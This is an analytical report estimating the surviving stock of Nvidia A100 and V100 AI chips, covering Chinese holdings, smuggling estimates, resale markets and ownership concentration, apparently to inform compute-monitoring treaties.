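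Epoch AI infers its A800 count from Nvidia's revenue in China, which was 19% of data-center sales while the A800 was legal. It has to divide that revenue between the A800 and the H800, the Chinese version of the H100, because Nvidia never reported them separately. It estimates that Nvidia sold 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. An H800 cost more than twice as much as an A800, so if Nvidia sold only half as many H800s and earned the rest of the money from A800s, the A800 count would rise to about 260,000, well above the top of Epoch AI's range.

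The table combines the uncertainty about total sales with the uncertainty about China's share:

| Chip | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, sold to China before the controls | 85,000 | 180,000 | 330,000 |
| A800 | 93,000 | 121,000 | 158,000 |
| Both | 180,000 | 300,000 | 490,000 |

Epoch AI attributes these chips to customers based in mainland China, but some of those customers may have installed them elsewhere. For example, a Chinese internet company with users in Southeast Asia might have put its A100s in Singapore.

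There is no comparable estimate for the V100. If China's share was also 10 to 20%, it bought 70,000 to 140,000 of the roughly 700,000 that Nvidia sold, but this is little more than a guess. At the loss rate of 10% a year assumed earlier for V100s, 30,000 to 60,000 of them would still be in service.

### Known holders

Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Any Chinese organization that built a large AI cluster between 2018 and 2022 therefore very probably bought V100s or A100s. Only a few have published numbers:

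| Holder | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer | 10,000 A100s | Documented in a 2024 paper by its engineers, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* |
| ByteDance | More than 10,000 A100s or A800s in one cluster | Documented in a 2024 paper by its engineers, *MegaScale* |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 4,704 A100s in two clusters | Documented in a 2024 paper on its data center |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent | About 100,000 A800s | Orders for 2023, reported by the *Financial Times* |

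High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded the AI developer DeepSeek, bought its A100s as cards, which are easier to move. At half of peak speed, its 10,000 cards could together reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 10²⁴ operations, in about a week. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has the best-documented A100 clusters in the Chinese public sector.

The three papers account for about 25,000 chips, or 8% of the middle estimate of legal sales. They describe the clusters as they were in 2023 or 2024, and the owners may have moved or sold some of the chips since then.

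The reported order is much larger but less certain. Epoch AI counts 93,000 A800s sold to all customers in 2023, fewer than these four companies had reportedly ordered. The companies may have bought nearly all of that year's A800s, the October ban may have stopped the last deliveries, or Epoch AI's count may be too low. If most of the order arrived, the four companies received close to a third of the legal stock from that order alone. The A100s they bought earlier could bring their share to half or more, so officials in Beijing could find much of the country's stock by questioning these companies.

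In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the policy analyst Gregory Allen questioned whether DeepSeek was telling the truth when it said it had used only H800s. A company with illegal H100s would have a reason to hide them. That reason doesn't apply to A100s bought before September 2022, so High-Flyer's account of its A100 cluster is more believable than a Chinese company's account of its newer chips.

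Ownership has also become harder to trace. Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books because they fear US sanctions, according to industry sources cited in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Another firm may legally own the machines that an internet company uses. An inspector who relied on published accounts would miss these machines, and a Chinese official who asked companies only what they own might miss them too.

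### What smuggling estimates can show

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases and searched three Chinese online marketplaces. The 132 listings they found implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they describe these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

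Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 together. It estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power. It blends two calculations:

- The first begins with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went astray, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales the figure up for cases that nobody detected. The result is about 530,000.
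- The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives about 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI puts it anywhere from 10 to 80%, and many of the allegations have yet to be proved in court. A third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, is 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are compatible, but their agreement adds little confidence because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model.

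None of these totals gives a number of A100s. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents had been A100s, smugglers would have brought in about 2.1 million of them, more than Nvidia probably ever sold. The researchers think most of the chips were newer. Epoch AI's comparison of the models puts the H100 and H200 at about 67% of the chips smuggled in 2024 in the CNAS estimate and 83% in its own. If all the others were A100s, the numbers would be:

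- CNAS: 136,000 chips × 33% = about 45,000 A100s
- Epoch AI: 169,000 chips × 17% = about 29,000 A100s

Those percentages are assumptions, and the reported cases do little to support them. Epoch AI lists cases involving about 157,000 chips, but only 466 of these, in three cases, appear to be A100s. The two largest cases account for about 130,000 chips, and Epoch AI assumes that more than half of these were B200s, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024. Large cases attract more attention from prosecutors and reporters, so the list could undercount older chips traded a few servers at a time.

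The history of the controls also suggests that smuggled A100s were a minority. Chinese companies could buy A800s legally until October 2023, and Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then. His industry sources told him that large operations were dealing in H100s by early 2024. Buyers willing to pay extra for an illegal chip would normally want the H100, which was three times as fast as the A100.

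Customs records don't distinguish between chip models either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But customs officers record the value of a shipment, so the gap could represent many old servers or far fewer new ones.

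Adding 30,000 to 45,000 smuggled A100s to the legal sales gives about 340,000 chips. At the loss rate of 5% a year used earlier, about 270,000 would still be working, or a little under a quarter of the 1.2 million A100s that may remain worldwide. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 150,000 to 450,000, and most of that uncertainty is about legal sales rather than smuggling.

These chips are a small part of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 270,000 A100s would be about 4% of that.

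Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States has banned from export, so a company could declare smuggled A100s to Beijing without admitting that it broke Chinese law by buying them. It would worry that the declaration might reach Washington, as it would under a treaty that let foreign inspectors see it. Negotiators might need to promise that nobody would use declarations to impose sanctions.

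### Prices and idle chips

In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* relayed a *Financial Times* report in which traders said the price of used A100 servers had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan, or about $82,000. The article also converts 600,000 yuan to $67,000, which must be a mistake because it implies about nine yuan to the dollar.

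If these were ordinary eight-chip servers, the top price comes to roughly $10,000 per chip, about what a new A100 cost in 2023. Tom's Hardware attributes the increase to American action against smugglers and to Chinese customs officers, who were blocking newer Nvidia chips that Washington had approved. A worldwide memory shortage added to the increase.

Rents have risen too. In September 2024 Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The *Financial Times* found that by mid-2026 GPU rents in China matched or exceeded American ones.

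The change suggests that few A100s in private hands are idle. The cheapest A100 card in one American price survey rented for $0.534 an hour in November 2026. A Chinese owner who rented out an eight-chip server at the same price per chip would earn about $37,000 a year before electricity and other costs. An owner who left the server switched off would give up that income, or the chance to sell it for perhaps $82,000. A buyer at that price would need more than two years of rent to recover the money, so buyers seem to expect the shortage to last.

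Prices are weaker evidence about chips that owners can't easily sell or rent out. A state laboratory may need permission to sell equipment, and a university may not be allowed to keep the proceeds. Owners could also hold servers back, hoping for an even higher price. The 600,000 yuan figure was the highest price traders mentioned, in a market where an ordinary sale might involve only a few machines. If Beijing tried to pool idle capacity, it would probably find more A100s at public institutions than at companies.

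A thousand A100s, or 125 servers, would cost 75 million yuan at the top price, about $10 million, which is a modest sum for a state. But nearly all of them would have to come from owners who were using them or renting them out. Buying several thousand servers would probably push the price up further, and traders would notice.

The price rise also makes the smuggling estimates a poorer guide to 2026. The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, and the other two stop at the end of 2025, when an A100 server in China sold for about a third of the later price. Smugglers have had a much stronger reason to deal in A100s since then, but nobody has published an estimate of how many they have brought in.

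The shortage had not eased by December. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) summarizes a *South China Morning Post* report that dealers in Shenzhen had run out of B300 servers, the newest kind on the market. Buyers who needed machines at once were settling for H200s, H100s and even A100s. On November 16 the US government had barred Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely in data centers abroad. If the rule covers arrangements like ByteDance's rental of chips from Oracle, they would have to end, and some of that demand would move to chips inside China.

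### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

China has added to the shortage with its own restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported in September that the government had banned purchases of Nvidia chips. In November, Reuters reported that government guidance required new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and state-funded projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips already installed.

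The guidance probably led to the removal of few A100s. Legal sales of A800s had ended two years earlier, so most of the old chips were already in finished data centers. Unfinished projects were more likely to contain the H20, a later Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Any A100s that were removed would still have been valuable, and the obvious buyers were private companies, which the guidance did not cover. The rule could therefore have moved some chips from public to private owners without reducing the national total. It also gives state-funded centers a reason to say less about the Nvidia chips they still have.

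The import limits have had a larger effect, because they make old chips worth keeping. In November 2026 hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to bring them to the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). Even 200,000 H200s would have more than twice the computing power of all the A100s and A800s in China. If Beijing let the H200s in, the price of an A100 server would probably fall sharply, and some owners would switch theirs off. Hong Kong is Chinese territory with its own customs border, so a baseline declaration would have to specify whether it included chips there.

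Chinese chips could eventually have the same effect. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to 55%, from the 95% it claimed before the sanctions, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, sold about 812,000 AI chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, 方 reports, citing Reuters. But Huawei's output of its newest chip was still limited in mid-2026, and its software was well behind Nvidia's. Once large companies have enough Chinese chips, they may retire tens of thousands of A100s within a year or two. Beijing could then buy them cheaply from a few sellers instead of requisitioning them.

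## Resale listings, surveys and research papers: firms and small holders

Some V100s and A100s belong to holders that no list covers: banks, drug and car makers, hospitals, start-ups, university departments and dealers in used hardware. Each may own anything from a single server to a few hundred chips, and few have a reason to announce it. Epoch AI assigns about 60% of the world's Nvidia computing power to the five hyperscalers and smaller shares to other owners it can track, such as CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI. The remainder, roughly a quarter, is the closest thing to a count of what the unlisted holders own.

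Large holders own much of that quarter. Epoch AI thinks GPU clouds may own most of it. Sales to government-backed projects outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, but companies own most of those machines, and many of the companies are GPU clouds. Tesla alone reported having the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in September 2025.

The figure is also a poor guide to old chips. It measures computing power, so it mostly reflects chips sold since 2024, when GPU clouds and government-backed projects were growing fast. Both were much smaller when A100 sales peaked. Epoch AI's ownership data begin in 2022, after Nvidia had sold about 40% of its A100s and nearly all of its V100s.

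For the A100, a cruder subtraction is possible with the estimates reached so far:

- still installed worldwide: 1,200,000
- five hyperscalers: 585,000
- China: 270,000
- public institutions: about 90,000
- left over: about 255,000

That is 21% of the total, close to Epoch AI's quarter, but the match is probably a coincidence. The remainder would be 440,000 if the hyperscalers have 400,000 A100s, and 140,000 if they have 700,000. The remainder also includes the smaller GPU clouds' chips, so ordinary firms have fewer A100s than that. The same calculation can't be done for the V100 because nobody has estimated how many the hyperscalers bought.

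### Surveys of company hardware

Surveys suggest that many large companies run AI on their own premises. In November and December 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 515 business and technology leaders at US companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Sixty-four percent had begun building on-premises "AI factories" (purpose-built computing, networking and storage for AI), on a limited or full scale, and 88% expected to have done so by 2028.

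The software company Cloudera commissioned a broader survey of 1,500 enterprise architects and other infrastructure specialists in nine markets. As Virtualization Review (2026) reported in August, two-thirds said their organizations had moved AI work from public clouds back to private clouds or their own premises. Cloudera benefits from that finding because it sells software for such systems. A private cloud can also run on machines that someone else owns.

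Neither survey separates chip generations, and neither result gives a number of chips. A company with one server and a company with 500 could both be among Deloitte's 64%. Many of the projects are also recent, and a company building an AI factory in 2025 would more likely have bought new chips than A100s.

Public announcements have the same bias toward new hardware. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists 2,176 Blackwell chips at the drug maker Roche, 1,016 at its competitor Eli Lilly and 4,032 at the trading firm Jane Street. Its A100 chart includes no drug makers, banks or trading firms. Such companies may have bought A100s in 2021 in lots too small to attract notice. To find any such chips, a government would first have to work out which of its thousands of large companies to ask.

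### University departments

Academics have described their machines more openly. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, records one laboratory with 20 A100s and another group with four V100s and two cheaper A10s. David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University tests ideas on personal workstations, then moves larger experiments to a few shared servers with eight A100s each.

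The laboratory with 20 A100s has the 80 GB version. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require monitoring of 17 or more of those connected in one place, so a single professor could have a duty to report.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The A100 was one of the three most common chips, alongside two cheaper Nvidia models. Eighty-five percent of the researchers had no budget for renting cloud computing. They typically relied on machines their institution owned, because renting cost more. An eight-A100 server cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

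Khandelwal and colleagues recruited a small sample by word of mouth, Twitter and university chat groups. They asked what one person or project could use, typically four chips for a few days, rather than what a department owned, so ten students who share a server could each report the same eight chips.

In the survey, 41% of respondents could not run one job across several servers, a more useful result for an arms-control inspector. A university might own 100 A100s that can't train a large model together until someone buys a fast network to connect them. The National Research Platform, a shared computing system for American researchers, offers V100 and A100 servers "all across the country", according to *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (2025). Pooling access this way lets one organization send work to many scattered machines, but it can't join them into one good training cluster.

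### Research papers as a trace of use

Researchers often name the chips they used, so their papers can reveal machines that appear on no list. Air Street Press and the search company Zeta Alpha count these mentions in open AI papers. For 2026 they project 15,327 mentions of the A100, up 0.4% on 2025, and a 34% fall in mentions of the V100. The A100 still leads the H100 and H200, which together have 9,823 mentions.

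The projection extends counts made up to June 1 to the whole year. An earlier edition, Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025), did the same and forecast 38,735 papers naming Nvidia chips in 2025. The final count, calculated from the growth rate in the 2026 edition, was about 40,300, or 4% more. An error of that size could turn the A100's flat line into a small rise or fall, but it would hardly affect the decline in V100 mentions since their 2023 peak.

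Changes in what authors disclose also affect the trend. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. The share naming a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, so mentions of a chip could nearly double without any change in use. Air Street Press notes that authors who use shared clouds are less likely to name the chip, which lowers the count.

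Chen and colleagues found that V100-class chips were the most common in papers from the early years, and A100-class chips from 2023 onward. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more. The rest, about half, used three to eight, which one server can hold.

These figures show how many research groups can get access to a chip, but not how many chips exist or who owns them. Even if each of the 15,327 mentions stood for a separate eight-chip server, they would account for about 123,000 A100s, a tenth of those that may remain. The mentions must represent far fewer chips than that, because one university server can supply dozens of papers a year. Some researchers rent their chips, perhaps from another country. Other owners, such as a bank with 400 A100s, may publish no papers and so would not be counted.

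The fall in V100 mentions doesn't show how many have been scrapped either. Researchers tend to move to a faster chip as soon as they can, but the old servers may stay in use for teaching or for work that leads to no AI paper. If V100s had disappeared as fast as their mentions, the estimate that 300,000 may remain would be far too high.

Published models are no easier to trace. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) checked the description, code and any linked paper for each of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. For more than 40% of the models, they found no sign of the chips used in training. Where they did find a sign, it was often just Nvidia's software, which runs on every generation of the company's chips.

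### The resale market outside China

Small holders can also buy old chips second-hand. According to Hashrate Index, a trade site for Bitcoin miners, the main source is hyperscalers, which sell older chips directly or through disposal firms when they replace their fleets. Some also come from companies that close AI projects and from miners who had bought GPUs for other work. *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), from Barkr, a firm that values loan collateral, names universities, regional cloud companies and firms running smaller AI models as the buyers of A100s. In Barkr's early transaction data, eight-GPU servers sell about four times faster than single cards, because the buyer of a card also needs a compatible server.

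The largest known offer came in October 2026. The dealer Core 4 Solutions was asking $59.7 million for 300 racks of decommissioned equipment with 9,600 A100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. That is more A100s than the American supercomputer Perlmutter has. No A100 machine on the TOP500 list or in the Compute Index has exactly 9,600, so the lot may be part of a larger machine, a combination of smaller ones, or a cluster that neither list included.

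The asking price works out at about $6,200 per A100, including the servers. HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026) puts eight A100s and two ordinary processors in each server, so the lot's 9,600 A100s would need 2,400 processors, but it has 4,200. The other 1,800 are probably in servers without GPUs, in which case the price of the A100 servers alone would be a little lower. Eleven people were watching the listing, but that doesn't show that anyone would pay the asking price.

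Other published prices differ widely. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) is a broker's marketing article, and Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* is the home page of a trading site.

| Source | Date | Price per A100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mobile Company | April 2026 | $2,800–4,500 | Broker's range |
| Tom's Hardware | October 2026 | about $6,200 | Asking price for the eBay lot |
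| Stoa | Undated | $9,490 (80 GB) | Price on a trading site |
| Barkr | April 2026 | $10,000–15,000 | Valuer's range |

The two April ranges don't overlap. Some of the gap could come from comparing 40 GB cards with 80 GB modules, or bare chips with chips in complete servers. Barkr has the best data because it uses transactions as well as listings, but it sells valuations to lenders who want their collateral to hold its value, and its range matches what an A100 cost new in 2022 and 2023. For chips in complete servers, $6,000 to $10,000 each seems a reasonable guess. The top of that range is close to the highest price in China, which Tom's Hardware put at $82,000 per server in June. A thousand chips would then cost $6 million to $10 million.

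Prices for the V100 are even less certain. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) covers both chips but warns that its figures are not records of completed sales and should not be used to draw conclusions about the whole market. Since a V100 rented out at the lowest prices barely covers the cost of its electricity, commercial buyers have little reason to pay much for one. The most likely buyers are laboratories that want spare parts or more capacity for old programs.

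The volume of trade is unknown. In July 2026 the computing marketplace Compute Exchange began handling used GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. But these requests may not lead to sales, and the same buyer may have approached several dealers.

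Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, doubts that the market can absorb many old chips. He argues in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that buyers also need power, cooling, networking and expert staff, so they are largely the same kinds of company that are already selling. This is a good reason to expect few complete newcomers to own A100s. A hospital or small firm would find it easier to rent.

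His evidence from rental prices is less convincing. He cites rates of $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100 in December 2025 and concludes that owners were charging little more than their running costs. An A100 uses only about $0.07 of electricity an hour, so space, staff and other expenses would have to be many times larger to account for the rest of the price. The A100 also rented for 64% of the H100's price with a third of its speed, which suggests strong demand for the older chip.

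More A100s may soon be for sale, since the State of AI Report notes that owners are retiring several fleets.

### How resale breaks the record

Suppose Dell builds a server with eight A100s and sells it to a hyperscaler in 2021. In 2026 the hyperscaler sells it to a disposal firm, which sells it to a dealer, who sells it to a hospital abroad. Nvidia's records end with Dell or, at best, with the hyperscaler. Each later seller may know only its own supplier and customer. An inspector tracing the chips would need invoices with serial numbers from all four sellers, and could lose track of the chips if one invoice were missing.

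A dealer can also split a cluster among many buyers. The 9,600 A100s on eBay would fill 1,200 servers, each of which could go to a different buyer. The kind of sales records Scher and colleagues want to check would still list the chips under their first owner. That owner could truthfully tell inspectors it had sold them, but a company that had hidden its chips could make the same claim. Governments could require dealers to record serial numbers and buyers from now on, but this would not document sales already made.

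The unlisted remainder could also be larger because of resale. If the hyperscalers have sold 100,000 of their A100s to other owners outside China, the remainder is about 355,000 chips instead of 255,000.

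## Putting the counts together: how concentrated is the stock?

Five American companies probably own about half of the surviving A100s, so a government with authority over those companies could account for a large part of the stock by asking them. But the chips are probably spread over many buildings, most of which nobody has publicly named.

The table combines the estimates for each class of holder. A "counted" figure comes from a published number for a particular machine, a "modelled" one from revenue and market shares, and an "assumed" one from judgment. A800s count as A100s.

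| Holder | Low | Middle | High | Counted so far | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 225,000 | 585,000 | 1,025,000 | 21,248 | Modelled |
| GPU clouds | 15,000 | 50,000 | 95,000 | 0 | Assumed |
| Chinese companies and institutions | 105,000 | 270,000 | 475,000 | 24,704 | Modelled |
| Public laboratories and universities outside China | 60,000 | 90,000 | 125,000 | 31,084 | About a third counted, the rest assumed |
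| Other firms outside China | 30,000 | 100,000 | 190,000 | 11,936 | Assumed |
| Unknown | 25,000 | 105,000 | 190,000 | 0 | Remainder |
| All A100s | 460,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,100,000 | 88,972 | Modelled |

Each column adds up to one estimate of the surviving stock. The hyperscalers' and Chinese holders' shares of the total don't change between columns. The public-sector estimate varies less because it starts from machines with published counts. The low and high columns don't reflect the uncertainty in the shares themselves, which is considerable. Even if exactly 1.2 million A100s survive, the hyperscalers could hold anywhere from 215,000 to 745,000 of them, depending on assumptions about early purchases and resale.

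The split between GPU clouds, other firms and unknown holders is the weakest part of the table. The middle estimates leave 255,000 chips for all three, with about a fifth assigned to GPU clouds and two-fifths to each of the others. GPU clouds are assigned the least because they were small companies when the A100 sold best. The unknown row includes dealers' stock and chips that changed owners without a public record, but errors in any other row also affect its total. If the hyperscalers have 100,000 more A100s than the table shows, there may be hardly any unknown chips.

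The "counted" column excludes the 9,600 A100s offered on eBay in October because they could have come from a machine already counted.

### Why the public index finds so few

The Compute Index of the State of AI Report lists 43,784 A100s. The middle estimate of the stock, 1,200,000, is about 27 times that number, the low estimate about 11 times and the high estimate about 48 times. The middle estimate is about 13 times the total of all 88,972 chips with published counts.

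The difference between the index and the middle estimate is about 1,156,000 chips. It breaks down as follows:

- hyperscalers: 585,000 − 16,000 = 569,000, or 49% of the gap
- China: 270,000 − 0 = 270,000, or 23%
- public institutions: 90,000 − 25,784 = about 64,000, or 6%
- GPU clouds, other firms and unknown holders: 255,000 − 2,000 = 253,000, or 22%

Half the gap therefore comes from five companies that publish almost nothing about their A100s. The index has only one entry among the five, for Meta's cluster, and no A100 entry for any Chinese owner.

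An error in the sales model is not a believable explanation for a gap this large. If Nvidia had sold only 43,784 A100s in fiscal 2023, it would have received about $200,000 for each one, but the reported price was $10,000 to $15,000. If it sold 1.5 million in all and only 43,784 survive, owners must have scrapped more than half of their remaining chips every year. The model could be off by a factor of two or three, but even then the index would cover no more than about 11% of the stock.

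Epoch AI's clusters dataset lists 235,000 A100s, about a fifth of the middle estimate. The search behind it, by Pilz and colleagues, was wider and found five times as many A100s as are in the index, which is some evidence that the missing chips exist. Some of those clusters have probably shut down since the search ended in early 2025.

For newer chips, too, more is known about who owns them than where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but has attributed 15.7 million, or 78%, to an owning company. The attributions for Nvidia chips come mostly from dividing Nvidia's sales according to estimated market shares, so they give only the probable buyers, and an inspector would still have to find the chips. Both percentages are lower for the A100. Published sources name machines with about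 7% of the stock, and about half can be attributed to particular companies using market shares.

### Owners and sites

The five largest owners hold 585,000 of the 1,200,000 A100s, or 49%, and Microsoft alone holds about 19%. The 49% figure assumes that the five largest owners are the five hyperscalers. ByteDance or another Chinese company might have more A100s than Oracle's estimated 55,000, but replacing Oracle with that company would change the combined share by only a percentage point or two. The A100 stock is less concentrated than AI computing power as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies hold 71% of that computing power, including chips of their own design.

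A second measure of concentration is the number of owners needed to assemble 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 32,000 A100s. By the modelled figures, one is enough, because each of the five hyperscalers has more than that, as perhaps do one or two Chinese companies. Using only counted chips, it would take three. Meta has 16,000 in its cluster and EuroHPC has 13,824 in Leonardo, for a total of 29,824, so passing 32,000 would require a third owner, such as High-Flyer with its 10,000.

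A government that avoided large owners and instead approached university departments with 100 A100s each would need 320 departments to cooperate.

The number of sites depends on how many chips each building holds, and this is where the evidence is thinnest. The same three machines would do, but they are in three countries, and no single state could take them all. For other sizes of site:

| A100s at each site | Example | Sites needed for 32,000 |
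|---|---|---|
| 13,824 | Leonardo | 3 |
| 1,312 | One of Microsoft's Pioneer machines | 25 |
| 440 | Delta, at the University of Illinois | 73 |
| 8 | One server | 4,000 |

Microsoft may have 230,000 A100s, but the only ones it has described publicly are in four machines of 1,312 each. If the rest are in groups of that size, a government could get 32,000 from this one company, but would have to move or connect the contents of 25 buildings. Microsoft may have much larger groups that it never entered in the TOP500 list, so the figure of 25 is only illustrative.

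No known site has 32,000 A100s, the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. Meta's cluster, the largest known, comes to about 5,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten chose 10,000 H100-equivalents as the smallest size at which outsiders can still find most sites, though they caution that the number rests on a single analysis. That size corresponds to about 10 megawatts of heat. A100s produce more heat than H100s for the same computing, at about 840 watts each with their share of other equipment. About 12,000 of them would therefore give off 10 megawatts, and a state that gathered 32,000 in one place would produce about 27 megawatts.

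Scattered chips matter less if developers can train one model across several sites. An issue of the Chip Briefing newsletter, *Weekly*, discusses this possibility for Europe, where many clusters are too small for frontier work on their own. It notes that the technique pools existing chips but adds no new ones. If the technique becomes practical on old hardware, the number of owners will be a better guide than the number of buildings to how easily a state could use its A100s.

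### Chips inside a country and chips owned from it

Nobody publishes the location of most A100s. Epoch AI leaves location out of its ownership data, although it thinks that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. Country figures therefore need another set of assumptions:

- Hyperscalers keep 75% of their A100s in the United States, 10% in the European Union and 15% elsewhere. The only direct evidence is that three of Microsoft's four Pioneer machines are American.
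- Of the 90,000 in public institutions outside China, 40,000 are in the United States and 35,000 in the EU. More than half of the EU's share could be in machines with published counts, since Leonardo alone has 13,824. American universities probably have more unlisted clusters.
- Of the 255,000 with GPU clouds, other firms and unknown holders, about 155,000 are in the United States and 30,000 in the EU.
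- Chinese holders keep 250,000 of their 270,000 at home.

This gives about 635,000 for the United States (439,000 + 40,000 + 155,000) and about 125,000 for the EU (58,000 + 35,000 + 30,000). The other 190,000 are elsewhere.

| Place | A100s inside its borders | A100s its companies and institutions own anywhere | Five largest owners' share of those inside | Owners needed for 32,000 | Counted sites needed for 32,000 |
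|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 635,000 | 780,000 | 69% | 1 | 6 |
| China | 250,000 | 270,000 | about 58% | 1 or 2 | All of them fall short |
| European Union | 125,000 | 65,000 | about 54% | 2 | All of them fall short |
| Italy | 28,000 | 20,000 | about 73% | Not enough chips | Not enough chips |

The table puts 67% of the A100s outside China in the United States, which falls between two rough checks. Among A100s outside China with published counts, 53% are in the United States, but that share is probably too low because public machines in Europe dominate the published counts. Epoch AI puts about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, as of May 2025, which would give the United States 88% of the performance outside China. That share is probably too high for A100s because it mostly reflects newer clusters.

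The American count is larger by ownership than by location because American hyperscalers may have about 145,000 A100s in other countries. The reverse is true of the EU, where American hyperscalers own nearly half of the A100s. A European register based on the nationality of owners would therefore miss 58,000 chips that one based on location would include.

The EU estimate could easily be too high. *Weekly* puts Europe's working AI capacity at the start of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Both numbers seem to cover only part of the stock, since Epoch AI's worldwide total is far larger, but their ratio is still somewhat useful. Applying it to the American A100s would give Europe about 56,000. Published counts already include 21,604 A100s in the EU, which would be 39% of that total, while worldwide they cover only 7% of the stock. Europe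 may be unusually open about its machines, but probably not by that much, so 56,000 is probably too low.

In China, the four internet companies that reportedly ordered 100,000 A800s may hold 135,000 chips, half of the country's stock. They would average 34,000 each, so at least one would have 32,000 or more, unless it had put some abroad. High-Flyer's 10,000 would bring the five largest owners to about 58% of the chips inside China. The published counts total 24,704 chips in at least four clusters, which is less than 32,000.

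China has over a fifth of the world's A100s but only just over 5% of all AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, which excludes smuggled chips. Nvidia could sell A100s freely to most Chinese customers until September 2022. US rules then kept its leading chips out of China for years, although the US has since licensed exports of the H200. Old chips therefore make up a larger share of the stock China could declare, or leave out of a declaration, than of the US stock.

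Italy is an unusual example of a middle-sized state because it hosts Leonardo, a supercomputer with 13,824 A100s. If Italy also has an eighth of the EU's other A100s, roughly its share of the EU's economy, the total is about 28,000. The yardstick of 10,000 H100-equivalents requires 32,000 A100s, so by this estimate the Italian government would fall short even if it took every A100 in the country. The estimate is loose enough, though, that the true total could be above 32,000. Half of the chips would be in one building in Bologna, and those belong to EuroHPC, not the Italian state. A country of similar size without such a machine would have far fewer. In Brazil, the only machine with a published count is the oil company Petrobras's Pégaso, which has 2,016 A100s, or 6% of what the yardstick requires.

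### How much depends on the weak inputs

The hyperscalers' 49% depends on two inputs with little evidence behind them. The first is their share of early A100 sales. The estimate applies their 2024 share of Nvidia's business, 53%, to A100s that Nvidia mostly sold between 2020 and 2022. Suppose instead that they bought only 30% of those sold up to January 2022, about 40% of the total:

- early chips still installed: 1,100,000 × 40% × 30% = 132,000
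- later chips still installed: 1,100,000 × 60% × 53% = 350,000
- hyperscalers' total: 482,000, or 40% of the stock

The second weak input is the retirement rate. If every owner retires chips at the same rate, a mistake about that rate changes the number of chips but not anyone's share. A loss of 15% a year instead of 5% would cut the middle estimate from about 1.2 million chips to 690,000 and leave the hyperscalers' share at 49%. Their share changes only if they retire chips faster or slower than other owners.

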